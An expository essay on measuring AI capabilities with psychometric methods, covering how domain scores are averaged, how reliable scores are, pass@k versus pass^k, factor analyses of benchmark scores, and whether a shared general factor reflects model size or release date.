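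Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average can hide a complete failure. He applies several other averages to the same ten domain scores, including the geometric mean. This is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a single low score pulls it down. By his figures, GPT-5 gets 58% on the simple average, 16% on the geometric mean, and 0% on the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more.

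The 16% is less informative than it looks because it depends more on an arbitrary choice about how to treat a zero than on most of GPT-5's measured abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth. Using 1% instead would have given a result of about 39%.

Fourati argues that strict averages, such as the geometric mean, suit general intelligence because people's abilities depend on each other, and extreme imbalances between them tend to go with impairment. But a deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, one of the ten domains. A simple average would take away 10 points, while a geometric mean would give her zero or close to it, which few people would accept as a measure of her general intelligence. Whether a gap matters depends on the purpose. It may disqualify a system from a job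 that needs the missing ability and be irrelevant to one that doesn't.

Burnell and colleagues avoid a total and report a profile. One profile they describe is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. That may sound like an average person, but very few people would meet it. By definition, half of people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten were independent, the share above the median on all of them would be

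0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

In people, however, such abilities are correlated. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that every pair of faculties has the same correlation.

| Correlation between faculties | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even at a correlation of 0.75, four in five people would fail. Using this profile as the minimum for "human-level" would therefore hold machines to a standard that most humans don't meet. A system just below the median on one faculty would also fail, although its profile might be more balanced than almost anyone's.

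Burnell and colleagues write that a system meeting the median profile can match the abilities of at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would outperform only about 9% of people on every faculty, and the rest would be better than it on at least one. The paper's most demanding profile, the 99th percentile on all ten, supports a much stronger claim. At most 1% of people could beat that system on a given faculty, so at most 10% could beat it on at least one of the ten, and it would match or outperform at least 90% of people on all of them.

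## Whether a score can be repeated

Suppose S's makers give it the same 500 puzzles again, and it answers 450 correctly instead of 460. Its score falls from 92% to 90%, although neither S nor the test has changed. Comparing S with people or other models requires knowing how large such changes usually are and what causes them.

### Classical test theory

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, divides each score into two parts:

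*X* = *T* + *E*

*X* is the observed score. *T*, the true score, is the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. *E*, the error, is the difference between *X* and *T*. A true score isn't necessarily correct, because it includes any constant error, such as the bathroom scale's extra two kilograms. Similarly, if S has memorised the answers to 50 puzzles, those 50 marks are part of its true score.

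If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of the other two variances. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models, depends on which models are tested. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for every model. In a mixed group of old and new models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a reliability of 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. Among the leading models, true scores might have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, and the reliability falls to 2.25/(2.25 + 4), or 0.36. The same benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but be unreliable for ranking the best.

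Psychologists can't simply repeat a test, because people remember it, so they often use a second version or compare scores on the two halves of the test. Language models are easier to retest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that a model, unlike a person, can give independent answers to the same question. But repeating a question checks only one type of consistency. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that reliability also covers consistency across items, raters and sets of data.

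### What a 95% interval covers

A score of 90% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.34 percentage points, by the formula used earlier for S's 92%. The 95% interval is 90 ± 1.96 × 1.34, or 87.4% to 92.6%.

This interval combines two types of luck, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions the test's makers chose, and prediction noise from the model giving different answers to the same question. Two systems could both average 90% but differ in how repeatable their scores are. One always solves the same 450 puzzles and fails the other 50, so it scores exactly 90% on every repeat. The other has a 90% chance of solving each puzzle, so its score on the same puzzles varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.34 points. The formula gives both systems the same interval. A drop from 460 to 450 is unremarkable if S resembles the second system,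 but if it resembles the first, something in the test setup must have changed.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), advises evaluators to choose the confidence interval that fits their claim. The simple formula gives a valid interval for accuracy on a wider set of similar questions, but one that is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, since those are fixed. Asking each question several times makes the estimate more precise in both cases. The report also separates variation between questions from variation among repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% both on reading tables and on spotting invalid arguments. They answered the same question more consistently in the table task, but their success varied more from one question to another.

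The formula leaves out errors from the question's wording, the grader and the rest of the test setup. These errors can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points. Graders often go unchecked. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The papers were chosen to illustrate known problems, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

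A model's answers can vary between runs even when its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. One cause is how the provider groups requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance recommends running each item several times, reporting an interval or standard error with every result, and recording the provider and settings.

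A separate interval for each model is also an inefficient way to compare two models. Some questions are hard for both, so comparing the models question by question removes much of the variation. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for the usual test to call the difference significant. Comparing them question by question reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

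### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory extends classical test theory by dividing *E* into parts. Its central question, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), is how far a score obtained under some conditions generalizes to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher first lists what could vary. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, these were the writing tasks and the raters. A generalizability study, or G-study, then estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study, or D-study, uses those estimates to predict how precise scores would be under other designs.

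For S, a simplified version of the calculation is

Var(mean score) = σ²ᵢ/*N* + σ²_w/*V* + σ²ₑ/(*NVR*)

where *N* is the number of puzzles, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of answers to each puzzle in each wording. The three variances come from differences between puzzles, differences between wordings, and S's inconsistency. Suppose a G-study estimates them at 0.05, 0.0004 and 0.04. The middle figure means that a change of wording typically moves the whole score by 2 points.

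| Design | Answers needed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 puzzles, one wording, one answer each | 500 | ±4.7 points |
| 500 puzzles, one wording, five answers each | 2,500 | ±4.5 points |
| 2,500 puzzles, one wording, one answer each | 2,500 | ±4.1 points |
| 500 puzzles, five wordings, one answer to each | 2,500 | ±2.7 points |

The usual formula ignores wording, so it would give ±2.6 points for the design in the top row. Adding puzzles would narrow that interval without reducing the error from wording. Messing found in simulations that such intervals therefore miss the right value more often as the number of items grows.

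The main source of variance differs from test to test. Messing analysed 141 safety-benchmark responses graded by language models and traced 73% of the variance in the average score to the judges. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judges, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance and wording under 3%, so adding questions was the best use of a budget. In the safety study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct intervals were roughly two to three times as wide.

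An evaluator has to decide which differences between scores count as error. If a bank will always use S with one fixed set of instructions, how S performs under other instructions is irrelevant to the bank. "S reasons" is a broader claim, and most readers would expect it to hold for any clear wording of the instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

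### Success once and success every time

Evaluators who run a model several times can combine the results in different ways. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

A system that succeeds on 90% of independent tries has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4, or 1 − 0.1⁴) and about a 66% chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4, or 0.9⁴). A company could truthfully report either figure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the choice of metric affects what an evaluation measures, and asks evaluators to state which one they used.

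Pass@*k* supports the claim that a system can do a task if success by luck is unlikely. On the three-answer deduction test described earlier, a program that guessed would get at least one of four tries right 80% of the time. Pass@*k* is most useful when someone can recognise a correct answer. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that works.

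Pass^*k* supports the claim that a system does the task dependably, which matters more when nobody will check each answer. A system can have a low pass^*k* even on a perfectly reliable test.

The average score doesn't determine pass@4 or pass^4. The system that always solves the same 450 puzzles scores 90% on both, because repeating a puzzle never changes the outcome. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that users can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. The Princeton researchers object that NIST's draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want NIST to make them a basic requirement. In their tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025,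 accuracy rose steadily but overall dependability improved only slightly.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured dependability on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind and other Google researchers published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

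The makers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They applied the same rule to the variants, but with seven models. They then removed families if fewer than three of four people had solved the original prompt, or if any prompts were ambiguous or faulty.

Each of 18 models received each prompt six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their family scores, which require every answer to be right, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

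The family score, family pass^4, is the probability of 16 right answers: four to each of the four prompts. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This equals 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 therefore gets only 33% for that family, and a single marking error could have the same effect.

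Kelly and colleagues subtract this score from the probability that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. They conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the capability, since nearly all families had at least one success. Counting one success per family is too lenient to show this, because a model could fail three of the four prompts every time and still get 100%. The results for individual prompts are stronger evidence, since the top five models solved 97% to 98% of them at least once in four tries.

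Multiplication can show how much of the gap to expect from ordinary error rates. In the table below, the third column assumes that all 16 answers succeed or fail independently. The fourth assumes only that the four prompts are independent, and uses each model's measured rate of getting the same prompt right four times.

| Model | One try | Predicted from 16 independent answers | Predicted from four independent prompts | Actual family score |
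|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

Multiplying success rates predicts an even larger gap than the one observed. The models did better than either prediction because their errors were concentrated on certain prompts and families. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on individual prompts. It had a 97.9% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of succeeding all four times. Most of its shortfall came from a few prompts that it kept getting wrong. The gap therefore shows how the models' error rates affect someone who needs 16 right answers in a row, but it is not evidence of a further weakness beyond those rates.

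How prompts are selected affects the error rates. If a model got ordinary easy questions right 99.9% of the time, it would get 16 in a row right about 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday requests. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, so they could not have chosen prompts because those models failed them. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones, and in one family of prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Without a comparison set of easy questions chosen regardless of whether models failed them, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from selection.

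The benchmark also has no human score to compare with the family scores. People answered each original prompt once, without tools, and got 90.8% of the prompts kept in the benchmark right. That is below the leading models' single-try scores, even though the makers had removed the prompts that people found hardest.

A language model attributed 73% of the tested models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second attributed 72%. These errors are common partly because 58% of the prompts contain images, but the tested models also did worse on images. The nine models with the highest family scores got 83% to 97% on families with only text and 64% to 89% on those with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. A low overall score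 on this exam is therefore weak evidence about how dependably a model solves text puzzles like S's.

### How unreliability weakens correlations

Random error also makes two tests of the same ability appear less closely related than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this effect in 1904:

*r*_observed = *r*_true × √(*rel*_X × *rel*_Y)

Here *r*_true is the correlation between the true scores, and *rel*_X and *rel*_Y are the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose the true scores on S's benchmark and on a separate deduction test correlate at 0.80. If both tests have a reliability of 0.96, as in the mixed group of models above, the observed correlation will be about 0.77. If both have a reliability of 0.36, as among the leading models, and the true correlation is still 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.29. A researcher who saw only the 0.29 might wrongly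 conclude that the tests measure different abilities.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(*rel*_X × *rel*_Y) corrects for this, but if the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and may exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If one faulty test setup lowers some models' scores on both tests, the observed correlation may be too high rather than too low.

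Unreliability can also make a benchmark look more valid than it is. In Freiesleben's proposed network, reasoning scores should be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores, and a test whose scores were mostly random error would easily pass that check.

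## Whether tests of reasoning measure reasoning

Once S's makers know how repeatable its score is, they can compare how models score on its puzzles and on other tests. Close agreement with other reasoning tests would be evidence of convergent validity, and weaker agreement with tests of something else, such as historical knowledge, would be evidence of discriminant validity.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why a benchmark's scores should agree closely with those from tests of the same ability and less closely with those from tests of other abilities. If scores on two mathematics benchmarks agree closely with each other, but just as closely with scores on geography and history quizzes, they don't show that the benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. The benchmarks might instead measure whatever makes a model good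 at benchmarks in general.

### Several traits and several methods

Two tests may also agree because they have the same format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose S's makers write two tests of reasoning and two of knowledge. One test of each pair is multiple-choice, and the other requires a written answer. A hundred models take all four, with these invented results:

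| | Reasoning, multiple-choice | Knowledge, multiple-choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple-choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple-choice | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are the tests' reliabilities, and they should be the highest in the table. The other cells are of three types:

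- Same trait, different method (0.75 and 0.70): these should be high, because the tests are supposed to measure the same thing.
- Different traits, same method (both 0.40): these should be clearly lower than 0.75 and 0.70.
- Different traits, different methods (both 0.25): these should be the lowest, because the tests have neither a trait nor a format in common.

This table supports the makers' claim. Format has some effect, since the knowledge and reasoning tests correlate more strongly when they share a format (0.40 against 0.25), but the trait being tested has a larger effect. If tests with the same format correlated at 0.80 and tests of the same trait at only 0.40, the scores would mostly reflect skill with a format. If all six correlations were about 0.75, the makers would have no evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate in these models.

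### Factors in models' scores

A table for 50 benchmarks would contain 1,225 correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, summarises them by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If no set of loadings on one factor reproduces the table well, the researcher adds another factor.

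In an exploratory analysis, a program estimates the loadings without restrictions. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor, then checks how well that arrangement fits the data. Researchers have to name the factors themselves by looking at which tests have high loadings.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports an exploratory analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, which the paper calls comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning.

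The reasoning factor's two highest loadings were on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and BBQ, a test of social bias. School mathematics and pattern-finding also had high loadings, but two tests of deduction had low ones. Burnell, Hao and colleagues suggest that a model needs to reason to avoid a familiar but wrong answer, and that the factor may mainly represent complex forms of induction. The factor may also partly reflect training to follow instructions, since models with that training tended to score higher on it (a correlation of 0.44). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models, so the factors' names are tentative.

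Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed scores on 12 tests from 591 models, which remained after they removed near-copies from an initial 3,862. They expected the tests to group by the abilities in CHC theory, including fluid reasoning, but according to Kearns, no such grouping fitted acceptably. Their final statistical model had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge, but no separate factor for reasoning.

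The average correlation among the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on cognitive tests. The correlation may be higher partly because the models ranged widely from weak to strong. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it represents intelligence or achievement.

### The one-parameter item response model

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory instead predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

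*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2. On an item of difficulty 1, its chance is 1/(1 + *e*^−1), or about 73%, and on an item of difficulty 3 it is about 27%.

The formula gives each model a single ability, θ, so it assumes that every item depends on the same ability. Researchers can test this assumption across two benchmarks by fitting the formula once with one ability per model and again with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the second version doesn't predict answers better, the comparison provides no evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities.

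### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using both correlations and item response models. The researchers ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. Benchmark makers often describe loosely what they are testing, so the researchers gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, using HELM's category where there was one.

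The researchers excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored too little above the median model for the ranking to mean much. On the other four, their ranking of three models disagreed with HELM's, and they found that scores depended on following the answer format. On one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 items needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on those items. The exclusions left 48 benchmarks, of which 37 marked answers as right or wrong, as the item response models required.

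If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" named separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with the same label correlated, on average, no more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. The two summarisation benchmarks were an exception, but this may be an effect of method, because only their scores came from counting pairs of words that a model's text shared with a reference text.

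The item response models gave a similar result. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them using either one or two abilities per AI model. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the predictions rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
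| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. The large gain for that pair shows that the method can detect a difference. But this case is easy, because models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, and a single ability can't represent opposite trends. The method might still fail to distinguish two abilities that usually improve together.

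Allowing for a separate ability helped slightly more with a pair of reasoning benchmarks than with a pair made up of one reasoning benchmark and one knowledge benchmark. By this measure, the reasoning benchmarks had no more in common with each other than with tests of knowledge.

One explanation is that reasoning and knowledge are not separate abilities in these models. Another is that the benchmarks are a poor sample of reasoning. The tasks labeled as reasoning include school mathematics and law-school logic puzzles, but also deciding whether two database entries match, filling in missing entries, and, in HellaSwag, picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag as fluid reasoning, while Burnell, Hao and colleagues classified it as domain knowledge and found that it grouped with comprehension.

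The test setup may also have made the reasoning benchmarks depend less on reasoning. On multiple-choice items, the researchers told models to answer with only a letter and limited replies to five tokens. Models had no room to write out steps in the reply, so they may have relied more on quick recognition. The finding therefore can't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in models, but it does undermine a company's claim that a score on one of these benchmarks is evidence of reasoning in particular. The result was the same for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, so the inclusion of older models does not explain it.

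### The effect of answer format

Desai and colleagues found the clearest effect of method in tests of bias, several of which score race and gender separately. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, and the average difference between the correlations was 0.72. If these tests measured gender bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores.

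For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers compared the effects of a shared label and a shared answer format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers marked against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format predicted closer agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded the answers, the effect of the label disappeared.

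This evidence is weaker than it seems because every benchmark in the comparison with a language-model grader was a refusal test, and only one refusal test had another format. An apparent effect of the grader could therefore come from the difference between refusal and the other two subjects. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, which supports an effect of format but is only a single benchmark. Multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks were harder to tell apart, so format probably explains less about how the reasoning tests relate to each other.

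### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ, the bias test that Burnell, Hao and colleagues found to load on their reasoning factor, has the same problem in the newer data. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to notice that the information is missing.

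Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to their survey of recent releases, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that developers reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at identifying what a passage leaves out, and a weak model could appear prejudiced because it misreads passages.

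The result doesn't establish that BBQ measures reasoning, since the reasoning benchmarks were indistinguishable from the knowledge benchmarks. BBQ may instead track a general ability that raises scores on all of these benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that their comparisons don't control for such an ability.

### A cause shared by all the scores

Primary-school children with bigger feet tend to be better at arithmetic, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Suppose age correlates 0.9 with shoe size and 0.8 with arithmetic, and nothing else connects shoe size to arithmetic. They will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor.

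A factor analysis of shoe size, height, arithmetic and vocabulary in children of different ages would produce a strong general factor because all four increase with age. No single ability produces both large feet and correct sums. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation between shoe size and arithmetic would disappear, and increasing a child's shoe size would not improve their arithmetic.

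Some differences between language models could affect their scores on many tests at once, as age does for children. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, and so do newer ones. A general factor in their scores may therefore reflect how much training went into each model, even if the benchmarks depend on separate abilities.

### Removing the effect of size

Kearns examined how much model size contributes to the correlation between scores on different tasks. He measured size by the number of parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts. His data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation,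 but much of it remains.

In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities, those abilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. He concludes that the general factor was "illusory" and was a proxy for size.

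His results only weakly support that conclusion, because he not only added size to the model but also transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the ceiling at 100%. When he used the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors carried 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. The dominant factor seems to have depended more on whether he transformed the scores than on whether he included size.

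Adding size improved two standard indices that balance a model's fit against its complexity. The structured model also had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

### Removing the effect of release date

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release date in place of model size, which developers of the leading models rarely publish. Its data come from a public leaderboard on which Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same setup. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

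The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, but that figure depends on using three factors. The usual check, which compares the data with random numbers, supported only one factor, which would account for all of the common variance by definition. Release date explained about half of the variance between configurations on the largest factor (*R*² = 0.505).

Zhu then subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark, which lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand. Its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

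Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as carrying out procedures at a bank, and Zhu calls them economic. How well they predict real work is a separate matter. Zhu wanted to know whether they measure anything that a general index of ability misses, and tested this in two ways:

- The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own after the adjustment for date. They did not, since the data still supported only one factor.
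- The predictive test was whether several factors, calculated from the other 11 benchmarks, predicted scores on an economic benchmark better than a simple average of those benchmarks did. They did, accounting for 81% of the variance where the average accounted for 77%.

Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. To count as a separate factor, a pattern has to be larger than chance would produce in a sample of 96, but a much smaller pattern can still improve predictions. Zhu therefore recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid run both tests and report which ones it passed.

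The predictive result held for linear methods, but methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, did better with the simple average. Using several factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks. This suggests that the 12 benchmarks together measure more than one dimension, but it does not show that the economic ones measure something distinct.

S's makers could run the same two tests on their puzzles. They would need many models' release dates and their scores on both the puzzles and an existing set of benchmarks. If the puzzles failed both tests, the makers would have no grounds for reporting a "reasoning" score separately from a general one.

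### From correlated scores to one ability

Other researchers have found similar factors in different sets of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19.

| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
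| Kearns, before changing the model | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Zhu, before adjusting for date | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance the tests have in common. They also depend on which tests a researcher includes. The 90% figure comes from five benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In the same paper, HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five.

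Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across models, but this does not show that each model has one ability that produces all its scores. A developer could build every model from separate, unconnected parts for arithmetic, law and spelling, and give each new model a larger budget that improves all three parts. The scores would then produce a strong general factor, although none of the models had a general ability.

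Scores on different tests can also correlate because the tests require some of the same skills. Burnell, Hao and colleagues note that complex tasks tend to require a combination of abilities. For example, a law exam and a mathematics problem both require careful reading, so models that read well tend to do better on both.

### Why a general factor may still be useful

A defender of the general factor can accept all of this and reply that the factor still predicts performance. In Zhu's data, the average of 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in scores on an economic benchmark left out of that average. A buyer who knows only S's average on other tests has a good guide to how S would rank on a new one, regardless of how S works internally.

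The defender can also argue that adjusting for size or date removes too much. Older children are better at arithmetic, and comparing only children of the same age hides that improvement. Zhu similarly argues that part of the trend across release dates is real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods. If larger models are more able because they are larger, any accurate measure of ability will correlate with size. The correlation that Kearns found is therefore compatible with general ability being either real or illusory.

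This is a good defence of using a general score to make predictions, but a weaker one of calling that score "reasoning", since the same factor could just as well be called "knowledge" or "amount of training". A general score that mostly reflects progress over time is also less helpful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

### Experiments on single models

Studies that compare S with other models can't show how abilities are organised inside S, because the models differ in many ways at once. An experiment can alter one thing about S and measure which scores change. Kearns, whose study was purely observational, suggests that future work intervene on the internal circuits associated with a capability.

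Some experiments don't require access to a model's internals. S's makers could raise its reasoning effort, as Kelly and colleagues did with Gemini 4 Carbon, and compare the effect on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. If extra effort raised only the reasoning score, the two tests would depend on at least partly different things in S, even if their scores correlated at 0.9 across models.

One such result might have a simpler explanation. For example, S might already have been near the maximum score on the knowledge test. The makers would have a stronger case if they also found a change with the opposite effect. They could train a version of S without texts on medieval history and check whether its history score fell while its deduction score stayed the same. If every change they tried moved both scores together, that would be better evidence for a single ability in S than any correlation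 across models. They would then have to repeat the experiments on other models, since a model with different training might combine abilities that are separate in S.

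## High scores that have another explanation

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans add numbers, read words and name dates by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, charged no admission and believed he had taught Hans to think. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that the horse Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. For sums, two people each whispered a number in his ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the questioners repeated the test knowing the totals.

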